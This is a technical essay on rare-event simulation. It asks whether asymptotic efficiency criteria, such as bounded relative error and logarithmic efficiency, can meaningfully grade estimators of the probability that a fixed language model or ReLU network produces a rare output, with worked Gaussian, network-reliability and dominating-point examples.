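# Whether asymptotic rare-event efficiency criteria apply to a fixed neural network

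## Estimating the probability that one model outputs one token

Rare-event simulation estimates the probabilities of events too infrequent to appear in a practical number of runs. Researchers have traditionally used it to study queue overflows, failures of reliable computer systems and large portfolio losses. More recently, they have applied its methods to neural networks, where the rare event is an output that a trained model almost never produces.

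Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, gave the problem an exact form for language models. A language model reads a sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next one. Take a model M whose training is over and whose parameters no longer change. Take also an input distribution D, specified exactly enough for a computer to draw from it, and one target token t. Decoding is deterministic: the model always outputs its top-scoring token, so the same input always yields the same output. The target probability is then

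p = Pr[M(x) = t], with x drawn from D.

Only the input is random. Wu and Hilton's input distributions include one of hexadecimal characters and one that imitates Python code ending in a colon. In both, the token at each position is drawn independently of the others. A model may often output a given token after Python code but almost never after Spanish words, so p depends on both the model and the input distribution. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) addresses the same problem, with target probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, in which the prompt is fixed and the model samples its reply at random. That probability describes the replies to one prompt, so it cannot be substituted for p.

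Small output probabilities matter in practice because models are used at large scale and because their inputs can change. Liu and colleagues cite more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day, at which a behaviour with probability one in a million would appear thousands of times daily. Wu and Hilton add that inputs in deployment may differ from those in training, sometimes because an adversary chose them, and that a previously negligible event can then become common. They concede that a single forbidden token would be easy to filter out. The behaviours that worry them involve long stretches of generated text, and they use the single-token problem as a simplified setting for comparing methods.

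### Logits and the margin

Before it outputs anything, the model assigns a score, called a logit, to every token in its vocabulary. The models in Wu and Hilton's study have 48,262 tokens to score. An invented vocabulary of four is enough to show the idea, with "moon" as the target token:

| Input | the | cat | run | moon | Output | Margin of "moon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | −1.0 | the | −7.0 |
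| B | 3.5 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 | cat | −0.8 |
| C | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.9 | moon | 0.5 |

The margin is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token. On input B that is 3.2 − 4.0 = −0.8. Ties aside, the model outputs the target token exactly when the margin is positive, so p is also the probability of a positive margin. The model doesn't output "moon" on either A or B, but the margin shows that it came close on B and not on A. Several estimators depend on this information.

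The target probability p is the sum of D(x) over all inputs x on which the model outputs t. Every term is computable, so in principle we could calculate p exactly. But with 1,000 possible tokens at each of 30 positions, there are 10⁹⁰ inputs, which is too many to enumerate, so we have to sample.

### What plain sampling costs

Plain sampling draws n inputs from D, runs the model on each and takes the fraction of hits, meaning inputs on which the model output t. To see how accurate this is, let Z equal 1 on a hit and 0 otherwise. Its mean is p. Since Z² = Z, the mean of Z² is also p, and the variance of Z is p − p² = p(1 − p). Averaging n independent draws divides the variance by n. The relative error of an estimator is its standard deviation divided by the probability it estimates, which here comes to

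√(p(1 − p)/n) / p = √((1 − p)/(np)).

For small p, the relative error is nearly 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of hits. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 expected hits, however rare the event is.

Suppose p = 10⁻⁸. Getting a hundred hits then takes about 10¹⁰ draws, each requiring one model call. Now suppose the estimator has a budget of 2¹⁶ = 65,536 model calls, as Wu and Hilton set for their estimators. The expected number of hits is 0.00066. A run of the estimator has a 99.93% chance of producing no hits, in which case the estimate is zero. About once in 1,500 runs, it produces a single hit, and the estimate is 1/65,536, roughly 1,500 times too large. The estimator is unbiased because the average over all runs is p, but no individual run gives an estimate close to p.

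### Why the error is relative, and the accuracy goal

*Inverse Sampling for Nonasymptotic Sequential Estimation of Bounded Variable Means* (2007) observes that a good absolute-error estimate of a small mean is typically a poor relative one. The estimate of zero is off by only 10⁻⁸, but that error is as large as p itself. Standard sample-size rules don't prevent this. The Chernoff–Hoeffding bound, for example, limits the probability that a sample average differs from its mean by a given absolute amount. It guarantees an error below 0.01 with 95% probability from about 18,500 draws. The budget above is larger than that, but an error of 0.01 is a million times p.

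The difference matters because people multiply small probabilities by large numbers. If 2.5 billion inputs a day followed D, a target probability of 10⁻⁸ would mean 25 events a day and one of 10⁻¹⁰ would mean one event every four days. An estimate of zero fits both. So the error has to be small in proportion to p. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, write the accuracy goal for an estimate p̂ as

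Pr(|p̂ − p| > δp) ≤ ε.

The criterion requires the estimate to lie within a fraction δ of p with probability at least 1 − ε. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the estimate has to fall within 10% of the true value in at least 95% of runs. An estimate of zero fails whenever p is positive, because its error is p, which is larger than δp when δ is less than one. If p is zero, only an estimate of zero succeeds, and *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) sets that case aside for this reason.

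This goal is stricter than a relative error of 10%. If the estimates follow a bell curve, an estimator with a relative error of 10% lands within 10% of p only about two times in three. Chebyshev's inequality, which needs nothing but the variance, links the two notions. For an average of n independent unbiased samples Z, it gives

Pr(|p̂ − p| > δp) ≤ Var(Z)/(nδ²p²),

so n = Var(Z)/(εδ²p²) samples are enough. For plain sampling at p = 10⁻⁸, with the same δ and ε, that is 2 × 10¹¹ draws. The inequality is cautious. The normal approximation in Nakayama and Tuffin (2023), in *Efficiency of Estimating Functions of Means in Rare-Event Contexts*, puts the number at (1.96/δ)² times the squared relative error of one sample, or about 3.8 × 10¹⁰.

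Both formulas contain p, which is unknown in advance. *Tight relative estimation in the mean of Bernoulli random variables* (Huber, 2022) avoids this problem by drawing until a preset number k of hits has occurred, then estimating p from the number of draws needed. With a small added randomisation of the waiting times, the distribution of p̂/p no longer depends on p, so k can be fixed beforehand. For accuracy within 10% with 99% probability, k is 661. The average number of draws is still k/p, or 6.6 × 10¹⁰ in the running example.

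*An unbiased estimate for the mean of a {0,1} random variable* (2013), an earlier paper on the same scheme, proves a lower bound on the expected number of draws for any method that uses only a stream of hits and misses and meets the accuracy goal for every p up to one half. The bound grows as 1/p, whatever the stopping rule. With δ = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and p = 10⁻⁸, it is about 8 × 10⁹ draws. To succeed with 65,536 model calls, an estimator has to use something besides hits and misses on inputs from D, such as the margin, the model's gradients or a different choice of inputs.

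### Importance sampling

Importance sampling changes the inputs. It draws them from a proposal distribution q under which the event is more common, and corrects for the change by weighting each hit. Write 1[M(x) = t] for the quantity that equals 1 on a hit and 0 otherwise. The estimate from n draws x₁, …, xₙ is

p̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ (D(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)) · 1[M(xᵢ) = t].

The weight D(x)/q(x) is small for inputs that q over-represents. The estimator is unbiased as long as q gives some probability to every input that D can produce and on which the model outputs t. The proof takes two lines, with sums over the inputs that q can produce:

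E[p̂] = Σₓ q(x) · (D(x)/q(x)) · 1[M(x) = t]

= Σₓ D(x) · 1[M(x) = t] = p.

An invented example shows how large the gain can be. Suppose the model outputs t exactly when one particular token is in position 1 and another is in position 2, and D gives each of them probability 10⁻⁴, independently. Then p = 10⁻⁸. If the proposal puts each trigger token in its place with probability one half and otherwise follows D, a quarter of draws are hits, each with weight 10⁻⁸/(1/4) = 4 × 10⁻⁸. The squared relative error of a single draw is 3, against about 10⁸ for plain sampling, so a 10% relative error takes 300 draws instead of 10¹⁰.

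Suppose the model also outputs t on a second pair of tokens, in positions 3 and 4, which is as rare as the first and unknown to whoever designed the proposal. The true p is then 2 × 10⁻⁸. A run of 300 draws will almost certainly miss the second pair, because the proposal still produces it only once in 10⁸ draws. The run returns an estimate near 10⁻⁸, half the right answer, and the spread among its samples doesn't reveal the error. The estimator is still unbiased, because about one draw in 400 million contains the second pair and neither token of the first, and such a draw has a weight of about 4, which is 200 million times p. Those draws raise the squared relative error of a single sample to about 10⁸, twice that of plain sampling on the same problem. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007) says more generally that it is easy to find examples in which importance sampling does much worse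 than ordinary sampling.

The best possible proposal would draw only inputs that trigger the target token, in proportion to their probability under D. Every weight would then equal p, so a single draw would give p exactly. Writing down that proposal requires knowing p, so practical methods approximate it. One of Wu and Hilton's methods uses the model's gradients to measure how much each possible token at each position raises the target logit, then samples the helpful tokens more often. All such methods have to find inputs that trigger the target token, which is sometimes infeasible. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a post from the Alignment Research Center, gives the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function. Finding an input that produces a given output is computationally infeasible, but the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating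 the output as random.

### Splitting

Splitting reaches the event through a chain of intermediate levels. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) traces the idea to the 1950s, when Kahn and Harris, among others, used it to study the transmission of particles. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) applied it to trained networks. For a target token, the levels can be values of the margin, rising from minus infinity to zero, and p is the product of the conditional probabilities of reaching each level from the one before. If there are eight levels and one input in ten reaches each level from the previous one, p is 10⁻⁸. The algorithm draws a population of inputs from D, records the fraction that clears the first level, discards the rest and copies the survivors until the population is back to full size. It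 then alters each copy by small random steps that keep it above the level and leave the conditional distribution unchanged, and moves on to the next level. If the errors at different levels were independent and one model call were enough to refresh each copy, populations of 7,200 would give a relative error of about 10% for 57,600 calls, just inside the budget of 2¹⁶. Both assumptions are optimistic, because copies of the same survivor tend to stay alike unless the algorithm uses many more calls to move them apart.

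### A limit and a single number

Someone with one model and 65,536 calls has to choose among such estimators, and would like to know beforehand which to trust. Rare-event simulation theory grades estimators by how their relative error behaves as p goes to zero, using criteria such as bounded relative error and logarithmic efficiency. These criteria are defined over a family of problems in which p shrinks. Nakayama and Tuffin consider a sequence of models indexed by a rarity parameter r. In their queueing example, r is the queue length that counts as an overflow, so raising it makes overflow rarer. Bai and colleagues remark that they introduce their own index "for modeling purpose", so that they can speak of an asymptotic rate. The problem of M, D and t has no such index, and its p is one fixed number, perhaps 10⁻⁸. This leaves open which family, if any, the problem belongs to, and what someone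 with 65,536 calls could learn from a result about the limit.

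## What the asymptotic criteria require, and why a single problem cannot pass or fail them

Bounded relative error and logarithmic efficiency are formally defined for a family of events A_γ whose probabilities p(γ) tend to zero as the rarity parameter γ grows. The definitions also require an unbiased estimator Z_γ for each event, usually from a single procedure that takes γ as an input. Choi and Glynn (2025) remark in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* that importance sampling theory "invariably" considers such a sequence.

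### The two criteria

Write m(γ) = E[Z_γ²]/p(γ)² for the relative second moment of one sample, which equals one plus its squared relative error. The estimator has bounded relative error if m(γ) stays below some constant C for all large enough γ. It has logarithmic efficiency if

log E[Z_γ²] / log p(γ) → 2 as γ → ∞.

The ratio is at most 2 because E[Z²] is at least p² (a variance can't be negative) and log p is negative. For plain sampling, E[Z²] equals p, so the ratio is 1 at every γ.

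Bounded relative error implies logarithmic efficiency. To prove it, put E[Z²] = m·p² into the ratio:

log E[Z²] / log p = 2 − log m / log(1/p).

If m stays below C, then log m lies between 0 and log C while log(1/p) grows without limit, so the last term tends to 0 and the ratio tends to 2.

The converse fails, because m may grow as long as log m grows more slowly than log(1/p). L'Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues, in *Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation*, give the standard example, in which p falls exponentially in γ and the variance is p² times a polynomial in γ. The relative error then grows without limit, but the ratio still tends to 2. They also note that the two criteria coincide in many models of highly reliable machines, where both p and E[Z²] behave like powers of 1/γ. Then m also behaves like a power of γ, and the ratio tends to 2 only if its exponent is zero.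 *Efficient simulation for dependent rare events with applications to extremes* (2016) adds vanishing relative error, a stronger criterion than both, which requires the relative error to tend to zero.

Each criterion limits how fast the sample size may grow as p shrinks. By Chebyshev's inequality, (m − 1)/(εδ²) samples are enough to meet the accuracy goal. Under bounded relative error, one fixed sample size is therefore enough for the whole family, however small p becomes. Under logarithmic efficiency, the sample size may grow, but more slowly than any positive power of 1/p. Bai and colleagues use logarithmic efficiency because bounded relative error is sometimes too strict to achieve, and L'Ecuyer and colleagues report that the best available estimators in queueing and finance often have only logarithmic efficiency.

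### The Gaussian tail

A one-dimensional example separates the criteria. Let X have the standard normal distribution, with density φ, and let the event be X > γ. Take as proposal distribution the normal distribution with mean γ and variance 1, so that half of all draws are hits. A draw x has weight φ(x)/φ(x − γ) = exp(γ²/2 − γx). Squaring the weight and averaging over the proposal gives

E[Z²] = ∫ φ(x)²/φ(x − γ) dx = exp(γ²) · ∫ φ(x + γ) dx = exp(γ²) · Pr(X > 2γ),

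where both integrals run over x > γ and the middle step completes the square in the exponent. Bai, Dieker and Lam (2023), in *Curse of Dimensionality in Rare-Event Simulation*, prove the corresponding formula for normal vectors of any dimension.

For large u, the tail probability Pr(X > u) is close to φ(u)/u, an approximation that goes by the name of Mills' ratio. Applying it at 2γ and at γ gives

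E[Z²] ≈ exp(−γ²) / (2γ√(2π)) and p² ≈ exp(−γ²) / (2πγ²),

so m ≈ γ·√(π/2). The exponential factors cancel and leave a factor that grows in proportion to γ, which rules out bounded relative error. But log m grows only like log γ, while log(1/p) grows like γ²/2, so the estimator is logarithmically efficient. Botev, Mackinlay and Chen (2017), in *Logarithmically Efficient Estimation of the Tail of the Multivariate Normal Distribution*, prove the same for a broad class of multivariate normal tails, where the relative error grows polynomially.

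m grows because the shifted proposal's draws land too far out. When X exceeds γ, it typically does so by only about 1/γ, but hits from the shifted proposal exceed γ by about 0.8 on average. The weight shrinks by a factor of e each time the excess grows by 1/γ, so most hits contribute almost nothing. Drawing the excess y from an exponential distribution with mean 1/γ removes the problem. Every draw is then a hit, with weight (φ(γ)/γ)·exp(−y²/2). Since y is small, the weight hardly varies, and the relative error vanishes as γ grows. The table compares the relative second moments of the three estimators.

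| γ | p | Plain sampling | Proposal shifted to γ | Exponential excess | Logarithmic ratio, shifted proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 741 | 4.4 | 1.02 | 1.78 |
| 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.5 × 10⁶ | 6.7 | 1.005 | 1.87 |
| 10 | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²³ | 12.7 | 1.0004 | 1.95 |
| 20 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸⁹ | 3.6 × 10⁸⁸ | 25.2 | 1.00003 | 1.98 |

At γ = 5, reaching a relative error of 10% requires about 570 draws from the shifted proposal and about 350 million from plain sampling. With the exponential-excess proposal, a single draw has a relative error of 7%. The shifted proposal does not have bounded relative error, but 570 draws would be few enough for most purposes.

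### Computing work

Neither criterion counts computing time, so an estimator can meet one just by doing more work per sample. In the Gaussian example, let one "sample" be the average of γ draws from the shifted proposal, with γ rounded up. Averaging divides the squared relative error by γ, so the new estimator has bounded relative error. It is no better than the old one, because each sample takes γ times as long to compute. Blanchet, Glynn and colleagues (2007), in an extended abstract also titled *Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation*, describe this trick and multiply m(γ) by t(γ), the expected computing time of one sample. The work-normalised criterion requires this product to stay bounded. The averaged estimator fails it because t(γ) grows in proportion to γ.

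Counting work can also favour an estimator. Cancela, Rubino and Tuffin (2005), in *New Measures of Robustness in Rare Event Simulation*, study the probability p that failed links disconnect two nodes of a communication network. Their example method has the same variance as plain sampling. It starts from a set of routes between the nodes that share no links. If any of these routes is intact, the nodes are connected and no simulation is needed. The method therefore draws at random the number of such cases before the first in which every route has a failed link, and simulates only that case. As the links become more reliable, the relative error grows without limit while the average time per sample, t, shrinks. Cancela and colleagues say an estimator has bounded relative efficiency if p²/(Var(Z)·t) stays above a positive constant, and they give a condition on the links under which this method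 has it.

L'Ecuyer and colleagues warn against relying on expected computing time alone. This time may be random, and if its higher moments are unbounded, the chance of finishing even one sample within a fixed budget can tend to zero.

### Whether the variance is well estimated

These definitions use the true relative error, which is unknown in practice. Users estimate it from the same draws that produce p̂, and the estimate can mislead them, as in the earlier example with an unnoticed second pair of trigger tokens. Choi and Glynn warn of the same failure in importance sampling generally.

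A bound on the variance doesn't prevent this, because the accuracy of a sample variance depends on the fourth moment of Z. L'Ecuyer and colleagues therefore extend both criteria to moments of any order k ≥ 1. An estimator has a bounded relative moment of order k if E[Z^k]/p^k stays bounded, and it has logarithmic efficiency of order k if log E[Z^k]/(k·log p) tends to 1. The original criteria are the case k = 2. A bounded relative moment of order 4 implies one of order 2. If the variance is of the same order as p², a bounded relative moment of order 4 also implies that the sample variance has bounded relative error.

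In one of their examples, the squared relative error goes to zero as the event becomes rarer, while the fourth relative moment grows without bound. A machine has two types of component, with two of each, and breaks down when both components of one type have failed. Failure probabilities are powers of 1/γ, and the probability p of a breakdown before the machine is fully repaired is about γ⁻⁶. Under their proposal distribution, nearly every run follows the most likely path to breakdown and returns a value very close to p. With probability about γ⁻¹², a run takes another path and returns about γ⁴ times p. That path adds about γ⁻¹² · γ⁸ = γ⁻⁴ to the squared relative error, but about γ⁻¹² · γ¹⁶ = γ⁴ to the fourth relative moment. Sampling the path with probability γ⁻⁸ instead of γ⁻¹² fixes the problem, because runs that take it then return about p.

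For the Gaussian tail with the shifted proposal, the calculation above extends to E[Z^k] = exp(k(k − 1)γ²/2) · Pr(X > kγ). The estimator is logarithmically efficient at every order, but its relative moments above the first are unbounded. L'Ecuyer and colleagues state the same result for sums of independent variables under exponential twisting, of which the shifted normal is the simplest case. This has little effect at γ = 5, where the sample variance from 570 draws has a relative error of about 14%. In their 2021 paper, Bai and colleagues instead propose a criterion, probabilistic efficiency, that doesn't use the variance.

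### Applying the definitions to one problem

Read literally, the definition of bounded relative error is trivially satisfied on a single problem with one value of p and one estimator. Every estimator with finite variance has a finite relative error, which can itself serve as the bound. For a token probability over inputs of fixed length, this includes every unbiased importance-sampling estimator, since there are finitely many inputs and each has a finite weight.

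At a fixed p, logarithmic efficiency is almost impossible to achieve, because the ratio equals 2 only if E[Z²] = p², which means the estimator has no variance. Plain sampling at p = 10⁻⁸ would then pass the stronger criterion, while the exponential-excess estimator, with m = 1.005, would fail the weaker one, logarithmic efficiency. The proof that the stronger criterion implies the weaker one no longer works, because it requires log(1/p) to grow.

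The definitions in the literature exclude this reading. *Importance sampling the union of rare events* (2017) defines bounded relative error through a limit in a sequence of problems. *A General Framework for Importance Sampling with Markov Random Walks* (2023) states that logarithmic efficiency makes sense only when the probability tends to zero. Nakayama and Tuffin leave it undefined for a quantity that converges to a nonzero finite value, as happens when a family repeats one problem forever, because they see no obvious definition for that case.

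A limit also does not depend on any single member of the family. If we used plain sampling at γ = 5 and the shifted proposal everywhere else, the family would still be logarithmically efficient, but the estimate at γ = 5 would now require 350 million draws.

### The same problem in two families

Applying the criteria therefore requires choosing a family of problems, and the result can depend on the choice. For example, the Gaussian problem at γ = 5, with the proposal shifted to 5, belongs to one family in which the threshold rises to 6, 7, 8 and so on, and the proposal shifts with it. The estimator is logarithmically efficient for this family, as shown above.

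The other family keeps the threshold at 5 and adds dimensions. Its event is that d independent standard normal variables all exceed 5, and the proposal shifts each of them to 5. By independence, p and E[Z²] are the d-th powers of their values at d = 1, so

log E[Z²] / log p = d · log(5.5 × 10⁻¹³) / (d · log(2.9 × 10⁻⁷)) ≈ 1.87 for every d.

The ratio gets no closer to 2 as the dimension grows. The relative second moment is 6.7 in one dimension, about 45 in two and about 300 in three. Both families start with the same event, the same p and the same estimator, and both shift the mean to the nearest corner of the event, but only the fixed-dimension family is logarithmically efficient. Bai, Dieker and Lam analyse both limits and show that this method is asymptotically optimal as the event recedes in a fixed dimension, but can lose that property when the dimension grows.

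In some models the choice of family is harder to notice. Cancela and colleagues let each link of their network fail with probability a/γᵇ, where a and b may differ from link to link. Suppose a network has two routes of two links each and a cross-link between the midpoints. The first link of one route and the last link of the other fail with probability 10⁻⁴, and the other three links fail with probability 10⁻². With γ = 100, a modeller can write 10⁻² as 1/γ, and 10⁻⁴ as either 1/γ² or 0.01/γ. Both choices describe the same network at γ = 100. The relative efficiency of the method is proportional to p divided by the probability that both routes have a failed link. As γ grows, this quotient is about 3/γ under the 1/γ² choice, so it tends to zero and bounded relative efficiency fails. Under the 0.01/γ choice it settles near 0.02, so bounded relative efficiency holds.

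A pair of contrary families exists for any estimator with a finite variance, including one for a token probability. Take the fixed model M, the input distribution D, the target token t and an unbiased estimator Z of the target probability p. Add a coin, independent of the input, that lands heads with probability 1/k, and let the new event be that the model outputs t and the coin lands heads. Its probability is p/k. There are two obvious ways to extend Z:

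- Multiply Z by the known number 1/k. The relative second moment is the same for every k, so the estimator has bounded relative error.
- Toss the coin, and count Z only on heads. The relative second moment is k times its original value, the logarithmic ratio tends to 1, and both criteria fail.

At k = 1 the coin always lands heads, so the two families share their first problem and first estimator. If Z is plain sampling and p = 10⁻⁸, Z has bounded relative error in the first family, where the relative error of a single draw is at most 10,000. Reducing that error to 10% still takes 10¹⁰ draws.

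It is fair to object that nobody would choose the coin family in practice. The families in the literature usually follow the mechanism that makes an event rare. Cancela and colleagues note that the rarity parameter can represent different things, such as a component's failure rate or the inverse of a buffer size. An engineer may well want overflow probabilities for several buffer sizes, and then the limit describes a range of problems that matter. But the event and its probability don't specify this mechanism. For M, D and t, someone has to choose the rarity parameter, perhaps a threshold on the model's output or the length of its inputs, and the Gaussian and network examples show that reasonable choices can lead to different conclusions.

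### The logarithmic ratio at one problem

At a single problem, the relative second moment is still well defined, and so is the logarithmic ratio with no limit taken. Write ρ for that ratio. By definition E[Z²] = p^ρ, and dividing by p² gives

m = p^(ρ−2).

For a given p, ρ is therefore m expressed on another scale. At p = 10⁻⁸, reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 530 draws when ρ = 1.9 (m ≈ 6.3) and about a million when ρ = 1.5 (m = 10⁴). Plain sampling has ρ = 1 and needs about 10¹⁰ draws. If each draw takes one model call, 65,536 calls are enough for this p only when ρ is at least about 1.65.

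Comparing ratios across values of p is misleading. A ratio of 1.9 corresponds to a relative second moment m of about 3.2 at p = 10⁻⁵, but to m = 10¹⁰ at p = 10⁻¹⁰⁰. In the Gaussian tail table, the shifted proposal's ratio rises from 1.78 to 1.98 while m worsens from 4.4 to 25.2. The ratio improves because log(1/p), in the denominator, grows faster than log m.

Computing ρ also requires p and E[Z²], which a user can only estimate from the draws. In the earlier example with one pair of trigger tokens, m is 4 and p is 10⁻⁸, so ρ is about 1.92. Adding the second pair, which the proposal distribution ignores, lowers ρ to 0.96, slightly worse than plain sampling. The estimate of ρ from a typical run of 300 draws would still be about 1.92.

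## Making the event rarer by raising a threshold on the model's output

To apply an asymptotic criterion to M, D and t, someone has to place them in a family. Four tests help to rule out unsuitable rarity parameters:

- The probability tends to zero along the family but is positive at every member. At p = 0, the relative error would divide by zero and log p doesn't exist.
- The actual problem is a member of the family, at a known value of the parameter.
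- A single procedure supplies an unbiased estimator for every member, and at the actual problem it gives the estimator the user intends to run.
- The estimator's behaviour in the limit bears on its behaviour at the actual problem.

The last test requires judgement, but the other three are too easy to pass on their own. The coin family described earlier passes all three, even though its extra rarity comes entirely from the coin, which has nothing to do with the model.

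Raising a threshold on the model's output is a more natural choice because it makes the event rarer through the model itself. A theorem also covers this case.

### One fixed network and a rising threshold

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, take a trained predictor g that outputs a single number. They keep g fixed, draw its input X from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and study

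p(γ) = Pr(g(X) ≥ γ) as γ → ∞.

They assume that g is piecewise linear, meaning the input space divides into regions and g is a linear function plus a constant on each. Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs) have this property. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise.

Rare-event theory more often scales the random input and keeps the event fixed. In a revised version under the same title, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2022) argue that the threshold is more natural to vary because it is meaningful in itself. If g predicts the relative speed of two cars in a collision, for example, higher thresholds correspond to worse injuries, and a safety engineer may want the probability at several of them. They also express classification errors in this form, by subtracting the correct class's score from the highest score of any other class. The classifier errs when this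 difference is at least zero. The margin of a target token is a similar difference, with the target's logit in place of the highest competing score.

### Dominating points

Suppose for simplicity that the inputs are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance one. The density then decreases with distance from the origin, so the most likely point in the event is the one nearest the origin. Moving the mean of the proposal distribution to that point extends the shifted proposal of the Gaussian tail example to many dimensions.

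One such point, a, is enough if the whole event lies beyond the plane that passes through a at right angles to the line from the origin. In symbols, every x in the event must satisfy a·(x − a) ≥ 0. A convex event always does. An event with a more complicated shape may need several points, called dominating points. They have three defining properties:

- Every x in the event satisfies a·(x − a) ≥ 0 for at least one dominating point a.
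- Each dominating point is the nearest point to the origin within the part of the event that lies beyond its own plane.
- The set has no redundant members, so removing any point would break one of these conditions.

For general μ and Σ, the same definition applies after replacing ordinary distance from the origin with (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ), which measures distance in units of the input's spread.

For example, a network with one input and four ReLUs can compute a function g that equals x when x is positive and is zero elsewhere, except for a triangular peak on the negative side. The peak has height 6 at x = −7, and its sides have slopes 1 and −1. At γ = 5, the event consists of the half-line x ≥ 5 and the interval from −8 to −6. Its dominating points are 5 and −6.

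### Finding the points by mixed-integer programming

Nobody can read these points off a graph for a real network, so Bai and colleagues find them one at a time by repeating an optimisation. The first search finds the point a closest to the mean at which g(x) ≥ γ. The algorithm then adds the constraint a·(x − a) < 0, which removes everything beyond the plane through a, and searches the rest of the event in the same way until nothing is left. In the invented network, the first search returns 5 and the second returns −6, whose constraint removes the remaining interval. An earlier conference paper by Huang, Lam and Zhao gives the same procedure for standard normal inputs.

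Each search is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The whole-number variables record which ReLUs are switched on. If s is the input to one ReLU, y its output, and l and u are known lower and upper bounds on s, then a variable z that can be only 0 or 1 encodes the unit through four inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ s, y ≤ u·z, y ≤ s − l(1 − z).

Setting z = 1 forces y = s, and setting z = 0 forces y = 0. Repeating this for every neuron turns the condition g(x) ≥ γ into a list of linear constraints whose length is proportional to the number of neurons.

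The list is short, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in its size. Small networks are quick to solve in practice. The 2022 version reports taking between 0.2 and 0.44 seconds to find the first dominating point for networks of 150 to 200 neurons, with no clear increase over that range. These times are weak evidence about networks thousands of times larger.

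### The mixture proposal and why it works

With r dominating points a₁, …, a_r in hand, the estimator picks one at random, each with probability 1/r, and draws x from a normal distribution centred there with the original covariance. A hit receives the weight

L(x) = r·φ(x) / (φ(x − a₁) + … + φ(x − a_r)),

where φ is now the standard normal density in as many dimensions as x has. The proof that this proposal is efficient begins with a bound on the weight. Every hit x lies beyond the plane of some dominating point a. Keeping only that point's term in the denominator gives

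L(x) ≤ r·φ(x)/φ(x − a) = r·exp(‖a‖²/2 − a·x) ≤ r·exp(−‖a‖²/2).

The last step uses a·x ≥ ‖a‖², which is the condition for lying beyond the plane. If R is the distance from the origin to the nearest dominating point, every hit therefore has a weight of at most r·exp(−R²/2). Averaging the squared weight of hits over the proposal is the same as averaging the weight itself over the original distribution, so

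E[Z²] ≤ r·exp(−R²/2)·p, and m ≤ r·exp(−R²/2)/p.

The remaining step is to show that p isn't much smaller than exp(−R²/2). Bai and colleagues split the event into polyhedra, one for each linear piece of g. They bound the probability of each polyhedron from above by dropping the constraints that have no effect at the polyhedron's nearest point, and from below by counting only a small neighbourhood of that point. As γ grows, log(1/p) therefore behaves like R²/2, so the bound on E[Z²] behaves like p², as logarithmic efficiency requires.

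In the invented network at γ = 5, p is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ and the bound on m is 26. Direct calculation gives m ≈ 13, so a relative error of 10% requires about 1,200 draws. This m is about twice the value of 6.7 for the Gaussian tail at the same threshold, because half the draws go to the point at −6, which contributes only 0.3% of the probability. Those draws are still useful because leaving out a dominating point can destroy logarithmic efficiency, as Bai and colleagues (2021) show.

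### What the theorem assumes

Theorem 4.2 of Bai and colleagues concludes that m grows at most polynomially in γ, and hence that the mixture estimator is logarithmically efficient. It has three hypotheses:

- The input has a normal distribution. A corollary extends the result to mixtures of normal distributions.
- The predictor g is piecewise linear. The 2022 version adds that the number of pieces is finite. This also limits the number of dominating points, because each piece meets the event in a convex set, for which one point is enough.
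- Pr(g(X) ≥ γ) is positive for every real γ.

The hypothesis of positive probability means that g has no maximum. A ReLU network satisfies it if its output grows without limit in at least one direction. A random forest never satisfies it, because it averages the outputs of decision trees that each have finitely many leaves, with a number stored at each leaf. The average therefore has a largest possible value, and the event is impossible at any threshold above it. Bai and colleagues present their method for both forests and networks, and the search and the estimator work for both, but the theorem, read strictly, excludes forests.

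For a ReLU network that meets the hypotheses, the threshold γ is the best available example of a rarity parameter for one fixed model. As γ rises, the event's probability tends to zero but stays positive. The family of problems indexed by γ includes the actual problem at its own threshold, and the search defines an estimator at every γ.

Whether the limit is relevant to the actual problem depends on the network. In the invented example, the peak at −7 is only 6 high. Once γ passes 6, the event is the half-line x ≥ γ, the proposal has a single component, and m drops to about 8. The limit therefore depends only on how g behaves at large positive x, not on the peak. A proposal that ignored the peak would be logarithmically efficient along this family, however poorly it performed at γ = 5. In a larger network, a high enough threshold also confines the event to regions where g grows without bound,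 and the inputs that matter at the actual threshold may lie elsewhere.

### The experiments

The first test problem of Bai and colleagues has two inputs, each ranging from 0 to 5. They evaluated a cubic function at 2,601 grid points on this square and trained two predictors on the results: a forest of three regression trees with about 600 nodes each, and a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. They set γ = 500, for which each predictor had one dominating point. For comparison, they used a uniform proposal, which draws inputs evenly from the square. Each estimate used 50,000 samples. The relative errors below run from the least rare setting to the rarest, and the last column gives the number of draws that would reduce the error to 10% at the rarest. That number assumes the errors are for a single draw, as in the paper's definition of relative error.

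| Predictor | Dominating-point proposal | Uniform proposal | Draws for 10% at the rarest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 2.5 to 5 | 5 to 40 | 2,500 against 160,000 |
| Neural network | 2.5 to 10 | 5 to 55 | 10,000 against 300,000 |

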